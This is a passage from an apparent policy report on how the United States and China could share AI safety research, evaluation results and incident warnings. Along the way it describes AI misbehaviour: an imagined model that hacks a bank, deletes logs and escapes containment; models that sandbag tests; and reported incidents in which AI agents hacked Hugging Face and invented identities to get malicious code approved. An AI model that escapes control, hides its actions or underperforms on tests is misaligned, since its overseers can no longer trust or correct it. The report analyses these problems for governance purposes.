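| Protocols | Unlikely, since they record existing methods | Minimal where knowledge is common | Little, unless they go into security details | No direct access, but states may push standards that favour them |
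| Infrastructure | Possible, since most tools have many uses | Possible, but partners may notice | May reveal existing national systems | High: partners could misuse computing power or tamper with software |
| Evaluations | Mostly indirect, when developers chase a score | Testing methods can improve a model directly | High for cyberattack tests, low for bias tests | High if partners get access to models |

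Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not advise against cooperating on any of the four. They favor verification because it usually confirms something a system's owner already knows. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. To guard against hidden flaws in verification software, they suggest developing it in public and paying people who find bugs.

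Protocols are well suited to sharing because they contain knowledge both sides already have. The two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on standards for protecting model weights, while each laboratory kept its own defences secret. Countries already share cryptographic standards while building their own secure systems. This approach works best when a protocol specifies the outcome a company must achieve and leaves the method to the company.

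The argument against sharing infrastructure is that it has many uses. Scientists could run safety experiments on a shared computing cluster, but someone could also train a harmful model on it. Bucknall and colleagues think a rival would struggle to gain a large advantage there unnoticed, because its partners would be using the same system. That seems right for a cluster but not for software, which engineers can copy and use at home. Some infrastructure is much less sensitive. For example, researchers can use the British government's Inspect program to run tests without learning from it how to build a better model. Bucknall and colleagues also consider it less risky to cooperate on testing the systems that monitor AI than on testing the AI itself.

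Evaluations can be sensitive even when nobody shares a model. Testers use elicitation, meaning prompting, tools or further training, to bring out a model's full ability. Telling early language models to think step by step greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and anyone who learned the phrase could use it. A developer who wants a dangerous ability can also use a test for it as a target.

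These judgements rest on expert argument and historical examples, not measurement. Bucknall and colleagues do not estimate the chance of a leak or how much a rival would gain from one, and leave the size of the benefits for others to study. None of the 22 authors works at a Chinese institution, so the ratings may omit risks that Beijing would see. The four areas also leave out interpretability and training methods such as RLHF, where spillover is easiest to see. The framework is more useful as a checklist for a particular project than as a ranking of whole fields.

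### How closely safety scores follow capability

The main attempt to measure the overlap between safety and capability is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 26 chat models a range of ordinary ability tests and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed, with the most capable model ranked least safe. *Safetywashing* treats anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the ordinary ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

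| What the safety benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on long texts, used in oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past safeguards | HarmBench, with prompts written by people | −31.4% |
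| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, so a company could raise them by building a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. Scores on some other benchmarks fell as capability rose, because the more capable models knew more about weapons and were more inclined to flatter. The study did not cover interpretability, because that field lacked well-established benchmarks.

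These correlations show whether more capable models do better on safety tests, but a realist is most afraid that a safety method will make a model more capable. To test for that, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the method. Ouyang and colleagues did something close to this when they used RLHF to train InstructGPT, and its scores on several standard ability tests fell. They called the loss an alignment tax and removed much of it by changing the training. RLHF also made the model much more useful to customers, so a reviewer who looked only at ability tests might have wrongly concluded that it had no spillover into capabilities.

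The models from 2024 are now far behind, but newer studies find a similar mixture. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Results on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with each other, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. In refusal tests, by contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, whatever their general capability. These patterns held for models from before and after October 2024. However, some of the agreement between tests came from their format, since tests graded by an AI model resembled each other more than tests of the same concept did.

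*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that, across 134 models, eight safety benchmarks measured three distinct abilities, including how strictly a model refuses requests. An agreement to share "safety research" would therefore cover several kinds of work with different risks.

The safety of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, may follow capability less closely. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with higher scores on two knowledge tests tended to do better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). But those models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44), though this correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added newer models. Models with similar knowledge scores also differed in safety depending on who had built them. This suggests that developers' choices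 affect safety and that some of their safety knowledge is separate from what makes a model capable. However, the main comparisons used only about 20 models, and the knowledge tests may miss the abilities an agent needs most.

No study in this report measures capability spillover, the effect by which extra safety research speeds up capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how to divide computing power between safety and other uses, assumes a strength of 0.2 for this effect in its scenarios with spillover.

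### Publication, a gift or an exchange

The imagined laboratory whose model hacked a copy of a bank's network and hid its tracks could publish the change in training that stopped the hiding. Alternatively, the United States could give the change to China, or trade it to China for something else inside a joint agency.

Publication would help the most people. Chinese developers could use the fix, but so could the laboratory's American competitors and university researchers, who might find mistakes in it. Everything in the paper would be permanently available, including to anyone who wanted to reverse the change and train a model to hide better. The company would decide what to release, and the government would have little say, since export rules mostly don't cover published research. Some companies screen their research before publishing it. Christopher Olah, an interpretability researcher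 at Anthropic, wrote that the company considers no area of its research automatically safe to publish. Staff weigh the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and difficult cases go to a formal review.

American and Chinese researchers already share a lot of research this way. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers. Realists who object that an agency would send knowledge to China should compare it with this existing exchange rather than with no exchange at all.

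A one-way gift would be more selective. The leading country gives away a result it has chosen and asks for nothing in return, as the United States did with the basic design of early locks for nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that a technique to stop an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval might be shared this way, if doing so revealed nothing sensitive. China would get the technique without paying for the research, and the United States would face a lower risk of an accident with a Chinese model. Under Grieco's formula, the gift makes sense only if such an accident could seriously harm Americans.

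The American government and the company would have partial control over what leaked. If they shared a fix for models that hide evidence of their actions, Beijing would learn that an American model was capable of hiding it. Chinese engineers might also refuse to run a rival's software in case it contained a backdoor. It would therefore be better to share a short explanation of the fix, which the engineers could test and implement themselves, than a finished program.

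In a joint agency, the United States could ask for something in return, such as Chinese research on the same problem. Access could depend on how sensitive the material was. Every member might see the general finding, while only a few named specialists from each country would see the training change and the evidence that it worked. The model, code and training logs would stay at the laboratory, where agency staff could ask for agreed checks. Both countries would gain, and the United States would learn more about Chinese models than if it published its own work or gave it away.

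Graded access protects large files better than ideas. A Chinese specialist could easily remember a training trick that fits in one sentence, but not a whole model. Findings that are harmless separately might also reveal a laboratory's plans when read together. The United States would probably not join if the agency's staff could overrule an American company's grading, so each country would need the final say on grading its own material. The agency would then depend on both countries to keep offering useful research, and could not require it.

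Giving China research without asking for anything in return is probably the best choice when the research offers a simple fix to a severe danger, since bargaining would only delay the fix. Trading makes more sense when the research is valuable but not urgent, because the United States can wait for a fair return. Publishing works well for general standards and methods for checking claims, which become more trustworthy when outsiders can examine them.

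### Can anyone sort safety from capability in advance?

All three routes require someone to decide which results are safe to share, and critics doubt that anyone can. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments about a safety field were a poor guide to how closely its test scores correlate with capability. For instance, resisting misleading text and resisting jailbreaks both count as robustness, but scores on one older test of misleading text had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while scores on the jailbreak tests correlated negatively. The scoring method can also change the result. Two measures of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right had correlations with accuracy of 95.5% and 20.1%.

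They propose measuring the correlation and reporting it with every new benchmark. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) accepts that there is no standard way to separate capability from alignment, and proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose correlation with capability is below a set limit. The limit would be stricter when more safety work remains, and looser when powerful AI is further away.

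That would be hard to apply to a project that has not started, because there is nothing to measure yet, but it would be easier for an agency that shares finished research. Before sending a training method to China, the laboratory could try it on a small model, compare the result with an untreated copy, and hold the method back if abilities improved. Such a trial would catch only some of the spillover. A method might help only large models, or only when combined with another idea, and RLHF shows that ability tests can miss what customers value.

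Most safety results probably have little effect on capabilities, and China would soon have found some of the others anyway, so many sorting mistakes would do little harm. But a single mistake could matter a lot if even one result in a hundred improves capabilities as much as RLHF did. Reviewers would do better to consider the worst plausible use of each result, and to spend most of their time on the few that could do serious harm, such as new training methods and strong oversight techniques.

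The United States could also wait to share a method until it is no longer new. That would reduce the harm from sharing something by mistake, without requiring anyone to predict how a rival will use the research. But if the method fixes a dangerous flaw, then during the delay Chinese laboratories may release models that still have it.

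## Sharing evaluation results without sharing tests or models

Evaluation results are easier to divide than research, because a test of a dangerous ability has several parts and a laboratory can share some without the others. The table lists the parts of a test in which the imagined American model broke into a copy of a bank's network and hid the evidence. The figures are invented.

| Part of the evaluation | In the bank example | What a rival could learn |
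|---|---|---|
| Threat model (who might do what harm, and how) | Criminals with little training use the model to rob a bank | Which attacks Americans fear, and where they think their defences are weak |
| Test questions | 40 break-in tasks on the copied network | Working attack routes, and targets for training its own model |
| Elicitation | Prompts, hacking tools and ten attempts per task | How to get more out of its own models |
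| Model access | Use of the unreleased model with its safeguards off | The abilities themselves, and answers from which to copy them |
| Raw transcripts | Every command the model gave, with its reasoning | Attack methods step by step, and clues to how the company trains |
| Score | 26 of 40 tasks solved | How far the American programme has got |
| Conclusion | Too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards | That such a model exists |

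A rival that already has a good model would probably gain most from the elicitation methods and the transcripts, because its engineers could try the same prompts and tools immediately.

Biological and cyber tests can also contain secrets that have little to do with AI. To write a good question about making a pathogen, a biologist has to know where novices usually fail and how experts succeed, so the answer key is close to a set of instructions. A realistic cyber test may include an unrepaired flaw or the layout of a real network. A government that puts classified knowledge into a test cannot share the questions without sharing that knowledge. Tests for bias or invented facts don't need such secrets, which is partly why Bucknall and colleagues consider them safer for rivals to cooperate on.

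Testers would have a reason to keep their questions secret even without a rival. If the questions get into a model's training data, the model may score well because it was trained on the answers, and the test stops being useful to anyone.

One score reveals little about how a company built its model, but a new score every three months would show how quickly its models are improving. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, knowing that a rival is close behind can lead a team to take fewer safety precautions.

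### One result in three versions

If the laboratory decides to tell the joint agency about its bank test, it could send the full report, a score with a summary of the method, or a notice of whether the model passed. The last two are sanitized reports, which leave out details that would reveal capabilities, methods or weaknesses but keep what the receiver needs for safety.

The full report would contain everything in the table except use of the model. Chinese engineers could run the same 40 tasks on their own model to see whether it also conceals what it did, and they could find mistakes in the American test. Chinese banks could fix any flaws they share with the copied network, but the engineers would also have 26 worked examples of how to rob a bank.

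The summary might report that the model solved 65% of 40 break-in tasks when given standard hacking tools and ten attempts at each, and that in nine runs it deleted logs of its actions. Chinese engineers would then know to give their own model tools and repeated attempts, and to look for missing logs. But they would have to write their own tasks, so they could not compare their score with the American one or tell whether the 40 tasks were hard. The banks would learn that they were in danger but not which flaws to repair.

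For the pass-or-fail notice, the two governments would have to agree on a threshold, such as solving half of the tasks. The notice would then show only that an American model had crossed it, so a model that solved 21 tasks would produce the same notice as one that solved all 40. The notice would also leave out the fact that logs were deleted, because the threshold concerns break-ins. That is a serious loss, since this attempt to hide the break-ins was the finding that Chinese engineers were least likely to expect.

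A threshold also requires some sharing in advance. "Half of the tasks" means the same thing in both countries only if they use the same tasks or equally difficult ones, so their testers would have to compare at least a few. If the governments set several thresholds to make the notices more informative, the notices would come close to revealing the score.

Reporting a result only against a threshold can hide a lot, as a recent American case shows. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, read the private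 version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

For the bank test, the summary looks like the best compromise because it would describe the unexpected behaviour without including the working attacks. For a test about pathogens, even a description of the method could help someone do harm, so either government may be willing to send only a pass-or-fail notice.

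### Testing without handing over the secrets

Companies usually protect a model during outside testing by allowing access only through queries. The tester sends prompts to the company's computers and receives answers, but never gets a copy of the model. Companies already do this with frontier models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave outside groups access to early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards, and let several groups read the models' reasoning.

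Query access protects the model better than it protects the test, because the company's computers receive every question. OpenAI has agreed in some cases not to keep testers' data, but an American agency with classified questions about pathogens would be unlikely to accept the same promise from a Chinese company. A dishonest tester could also collect thousands of answers and use them to train another model, a form of copying called distillation. To prevent this, the company would probably limit the number of queries and watch for suspicious ones, which would also limit the test.

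A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read, could protect both sides. The company would load its encrypted model and the tester would load encrypted questions. Inside the enclave, a program that both had inspected would decrypt them, run the test and release only the score. The chip would also sign a record of which program it had run. Bucknall and colleagues cite early prototypes of secure test environments that keep the questions private, so using this method on frontier models is still mostly a proposal. Beijing might also refuse to trust an enclave on an American chip.

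Cryptographic proofs are at a similarly early stage. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The company would first publish a fingerprint of its model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model. After the test, it would compute a proof that the model with that fingerprint had scored 65%. The Chinese side could check the proof without seeing the model. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the test, which is a serious obstacle with very large models. The proof also would not show that the testers had tried hard, or that the company had no stronger model elsewhere.

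Alternatively, both sides could show their secrets to a neutral tester. METR has done this for competing American companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved what METR could disclose, and it published one report covering them all. A joint agency could follow the same steps, with governments as well as companies approving the disclosures.

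METR is neutral between OpenAI and Anthropic, but Beijing would not regard an organisation in California as neutral between the United States and China. The agency might recruit testers from countries that both governments trust, if it could find enough who understood frontier models. It would also need excellent security, because an agency that held secrets from both countries would attract more capable thieves than METR does. METR reported in 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems for weaknesses, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

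### What governments and companies share now

Governments already test models together, but only with friendly countries. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which excludes China, ran a pilot exercise using the British testing program Inspect and a similar Singaporean program, Moonshot. With common software, institutes in different countries can run the same test and compare results. The American and British institutes have worked together more closely, and in December 2024 they published a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model.

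Detailed sharing can lead to quick repairs. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main testing body for AI, found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its demonstration attack got past the protections about half the time. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. If CAISI had said only that the product failed a security test, OpenAI would have had to find the flaws itself. The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse every week, using tools unavailable to the public. The United States and Britain are close allies, so none of this is good evidence of what the United States would offer China.

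Open weights have already allowed American testers to study Chinese models without any agreement. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests that METR ran in 2025 on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, without the companies' involvement. CAISI also evaluated DeepSeek's models that year and compared them with American ones. Running a downloaded model on a private computer also keeps the tester's questions secret, which solves the main problem with query access.

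Results from tests of Chinese models may be the easiest for the United States to share. It could report that a Chinese model gives dangerous advice on pathogens without revealing how capable American models are, and the Chinese developer could act on the report. The testers would only have to remove their questions and any unusual elicitation methods.

Results on closed American models are much harder to share, even inside the United States. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows that information to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase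 of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's evaluators.

The terms differ in what each company can remove from a report. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

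| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company may take out | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Further restrictions | None on the conclusions themselves | Nothing from talks with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it separately | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
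| What the evaluator may still disclose | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether the findings depended on it | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce will also give an unredacted version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms are looser than those OpenAI described in 2025, when outside testers needed its written approval to publish and the outputs of unreleased models counted as confidential.

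On 5 November, METR published a large study under its terms with Anthropic. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

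Like the summary in the bank example, the published study includes a number and a description of the method but little of the underlying evidence. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is the same as the realist's, except that it applies to every competitor, not only Chinese ones.

Both companies had pressed for more control. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that they feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals, and that negotiators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work. A person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

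Some researchers think the evaluators still see too little. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's evaluators could read the company's internal messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. If American companies are this careful with American nonprofits, they would surely show less to an agency with Chinese staff.

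### Whether a rival could trust a sanitized result

The evidence a company removes from a report is often what a reader would need to catch a mistake or a lie. Chinese and American officials might therefore dismiss sanitized results from the other country as worthless.

Readers who can't see the evidence could rely on someone who has. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, and judged the redactions by four criteria, including how much they covered and whether the company's stated reasons were good. Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had cut from its public report on GPT-5, such as some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and wrote that the cuts had not changed its conclusions. This helps readers who already trust METR. Beijing might accept such a review only if a Chinese expert could also read the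 unredacted material, perhaps at the laboratory and without taking copies, but that expert could still remember a useful prompt.

Once a company releases a model, testers in the other country can also check the reported results by running their own tasks. A large disagreement would make them doubt the sender's next report, which gives the sender some reason to be honest. This does not work for a model the company never releases.

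Warnings also deserve more trust than reassurance. A company that reports a dangerous ability invites criticism and perhaps regulation, so it has less reason to invent one, although a government might exaggerate to intimidate its rival. Believing a false warning would lead the Chinese banks to waste some money on security, while believing a false assurance could leave them open to attack. An agency could therefore accept warnings with little evidence and demand much more before treating a model as safe.

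An honest assurance can also be wrong. Some models deliberately do badly when they detect a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that access to a model's reasoning helped outside testers identify cases they might otherwise have missed. A score without transcripts could therefore mislead both the company that sends it and the country that receives it, and a cryptographic proof would only confirm that the model had earned that score.

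The date of the test matters too. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model comes too late to catch dangers that arise in training or while a company uses the model internally. Its example is an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, by OpenAI's systems much earlier in development. Even a very short report to the agency should state which version the testers examined, when, and whether they could read the model's reasoning.

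### Exchanging methods instead of results

In his speech of 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange testing practices. This would avoid part of the trust problem, because each country would test its own models and neither would have to believe the other's scores. Bessent also said the wider dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

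Some testing methods are more useful to a rival than test results. Advice to test a model several times during training, give it tools, or read its reasoning for signs of sandbagging would improve Chinese tests and reveal little that researchers have not already published. But the exact prompts and software that raised an American model's hacking score from 30% to 65% could make a Chinese model better at hacking. MacCarthy and Schonander want testing protocols and red teaming to be a key part of the exchange, so the two governments would have to decide how specific a "best practice" may be.

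Officials could begin by agreeing on thresholds for what counts as a dangerous result. American and Chinese experts have already done some unofficial work on thresholds. In November 2025, more than 30 of them met in Dubai to discuss a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). They worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side meant by "loss of control". Officials could take the same approach, using imaginary models instead of real ones.

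## Reporting AI incidents to a rival government

Officials can spend weeks deciding what to cut from a test result before sharing it, but a warning about an AI system that is breaking into banks has to go out within hours. The United States and China have one arrangement for such warnings, an incident channel they agreed in September 2026 to set up, and they have said very little about how it will work.

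### What the two governments have agreed

Bessent proposed the channel on 20 September, in talks with Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal covered incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented it as a line of communication rather than a treaty. China's official account of the talks did not mention the idea.

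Less than a week later, the two governments published texts that promise only "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes them. Neither text defines an incident or keeps the earlier limit to national security events. In November, according to EconoTimes, Bessent described a direct way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, which is a different limit, based on whose model caused the incident.

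Three incidents from 2026 show how much the definition matters. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website during an internal exercise, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. In August, it emerged that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. All three involved American models, so under Bessent's November description Washington might have had to report any of them. Under the September proposal, it seems that only the Hugging Face attack might have qualified.

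The channel also has no announced staff, and neither Bessent's office nor He's defends computer networks. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two militaries are due to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications. An AI attack on a power grid could therefore plausibly be reported through either channel. Companies have no stated role, although they would usually be the first to know about an incident. Stanciuc cites a Nikkei report that the American side meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but the published texts contain no such request.

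Christopher LaRoche warns in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for what to report and how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University would start with named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. He says in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that the two countries don't need to trust each other before setting up a reporting channel and need only admit that they share some vulnerabilities.

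The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did not fill these gaps. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks, but neither the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), nor reports of Bessent's interview the next day mention the channel. As far as public reporting shows, by early December the two governments had neither released further details nor announced that the AI dialogue due in November had taken place.

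### What a warning gives away

Suppose the imagined American model escapes from the copied bank network during a test. It reaches the internet and starts breaking into real banks in both countries through a flaw in their payment software. The laboratory tells the US government, which then has to decide what to tell the Chinese government.

Any useful warning would disclose that an unreleased American model can break into banks, which Beijing may only have suspected. It would point toward an unrepaired flaw that Chinese hackers could use against American banks that are slow to update. It would also reveal that the laboratory failed to contain its model, which would interest anyone planning to steal the model.

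Some of these secrets stay valuable longer than others. The flaw loses most of its value once the banks have patched it, perhaps within days, and the laboratory can soon close the gap in its security. But what Beijing learns about the model's ability could affect its plans for months. A realist should therefore worry less about the urgent parts of a warning than about the explanation that follows.

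### The cryptography disclosures

Some weaknesses take much longer to repair. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about weaknesses that AI had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, passwords and state secrets private. On 5 December, the companies said in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, had asked both companies to pause this research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), but the companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement.

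Software makers can often repair an ordinary flaw with one update, but replacing a weak cipher can take years because it may be built into millions of phones, bank cards and government systems. Until it is replaced, anyone who knows the weakness may be able to read private messages, including some they recorded long ago. Beijing could therefore use a full warning to attack anyone who had not yet switched.

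Removing the technical details would not help much. The obvious protective step is to stop using the cipher, and from that advice Chinese mathematicians and their AI models would learn which cipher to examine.

The Data Encryption Standard is a precedent for sharing a protection without explaining it. IBM designed it in the 1970s to resist a kind of attack that was not yet publicly known, and the US government adopted it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened the American advantage over other countries in cryptography. This was a relative-gains argument, and the secrecy worked in the sense that foreign users got the protection too. But many cryptographers suspected for years that the NSA had planted a weakness in the standard. Chinese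 banks would have even more reason to distrust an unexplained cipher from the US government.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026) argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If Goldwasser is right, secrecy gives the United States only a head start, which it should use to replace the weak ciphers. The incident channel is poorly suited to this kind of finding unless someone is already using the weakness. It would be better to prepare a replacement that outsiders can inspect and then tell everyone at the same time. China already knows from the companies' public statement that the weaknesses exist, though not where they are.

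### A notice for the bank attack

The escaped model is an easier case, because the attack is already under way and both countries need to stop it. The table uses invented details to show what Washington might put in each field of its notice.

| Field | First notice | What it could reveal | When to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Began about 02:00 GMT today | How slowly the laboratory noticed, if the notice also gives the time of discovery | Start time at once, time of discovery later |
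| Type of harm | An AI system is breaking into payment servers and deleting logs | That an American model can do this | At once, but never the test scores behind it |
| Systems affected | Servers that run one named payment program | Where to look for the flaw | Program's name at once, exact flaw once a repair exists |
| Whether it continues | Yes: the model is off, but programs it left behind are still running | That the laboratory lost control | At once, with an update every few hours |
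| Protective steps | Take the program offline, copy logs to a separate machine, block 12 listed addresses | Hints about how the attack works | At once |
| Technical cause | Not yet known | How the model escaped and attacks, and how the laboratory trains it | General cause within weeks; prompts, attack code, full transcripts and model weights never |

The Chinese banks need instructions before they need the reasons for them, so the most useful fields are also fairly safe to send. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests a similar approach to the wider relationship, in which the two countries could begin with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details.

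The hardest choice is whether to name the payment program. Here, naming it gives away little, because Chinese banks under attack would soon find the program in whatever records the model had not deleted, and the name could save them several hours. If the model had instead found the flaw on the copied network and never escaped, Washington should tell the software maker first and wait for a repair before naming the program, particularly since Chinese rules require companies to report such flaws to the government.

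The technical cause should come last and be described only in general terms. If one sentence said that staff had overlooked a test machine's internet connection, Chinese laboratories could check their own machines the same day without knowing how the model found the connection. A fuller explanation can help a rival succeed, which is why American companies got into trouble for helping to review Chinese rocket failures in the 1990s.

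The notice also needs a seventh field, stating whose system it was and whether anyone meant it to attack. Intent matters less in the early-notification convention for nuclear accidents, because people are unlikely to mistake a reactor accident for an act of war. But a Chinese bank that traced the break-ins to American servers would naturally suspect the American government. Sun expects the channel to be most useful for clarifying facts and intentions at the start of a crisis, when the danger is miscalculation. Admitting that an American laboratory had lost control of its model would be humiliating, but that admission is probably the part of the notice most likely to prevent retaliation.

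Under Grieco's formula, this notice should be fairly easy for Washington to accept. China avoids some losses at its banks, while the United States avoids blame for an attack it did not order and gets Chinese help finding the programs the model left behind. China's only lasting gain is knowing that such a model exists, which it might well have worked out from the attack.

### Aviation and company reporting systems

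American airlines once had trouble getting safety warnings to their competitors. In December 1974, an airliner descended too early while approaching Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a crew from a different airline had narrowly survived the same mistake. The crew told its company, but the warning did not reach the airline whose plane later crashed.

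The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976, the reports have gone instead to the space agency NASA, which understands aviation and has no power to punish pilots. Its analysts read each report, telephone the pilot if they need more detail, and then return the part of the form with the pilot's name. They remove other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If a hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA before finishing these steps. The FAA has committed not to use the reports against pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

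A joint AI agency could copy the aviation reporting procedure but not the conditions that make it work. Pilots trust the FAA's promise not to use their reports against them because it is a published rule they can rely on in an American court. No court could enforce such a promise between Washington and Beijing, so each would have to trust the other not to use a report to punish a company or plan an attack. A neutral body to receive the reports would also be as hard to find as a neutral tester. In aviation, NASA fills that role, and it belongs to the same government as the FAA.

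Removing names protects a pilot who reports an incident because there are hundreds of thousands of other pilots. But only a few American companies could have built a model that breaks into banks, so the Chinese government could guess which one sent the report. Also hiding the country would defeat the purpose of the seventh field. Anonymity would work better for near misses, such as a model that tried to leave its test environment and failed. An agency could collect twenty such reports from both countries and publish the common causes once a year.

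ICAO's rules for aviation accidents that cross borders, in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, state that an investigation exists to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation. It must notify the countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft, and each may send a representative. Annex 13 also lists what the first notice should contain, and countries are not supposed to delay it because some details are missing. AI incident notices should have the same rule against delay, since otherwise a government could always stall by saying it was still investigating.

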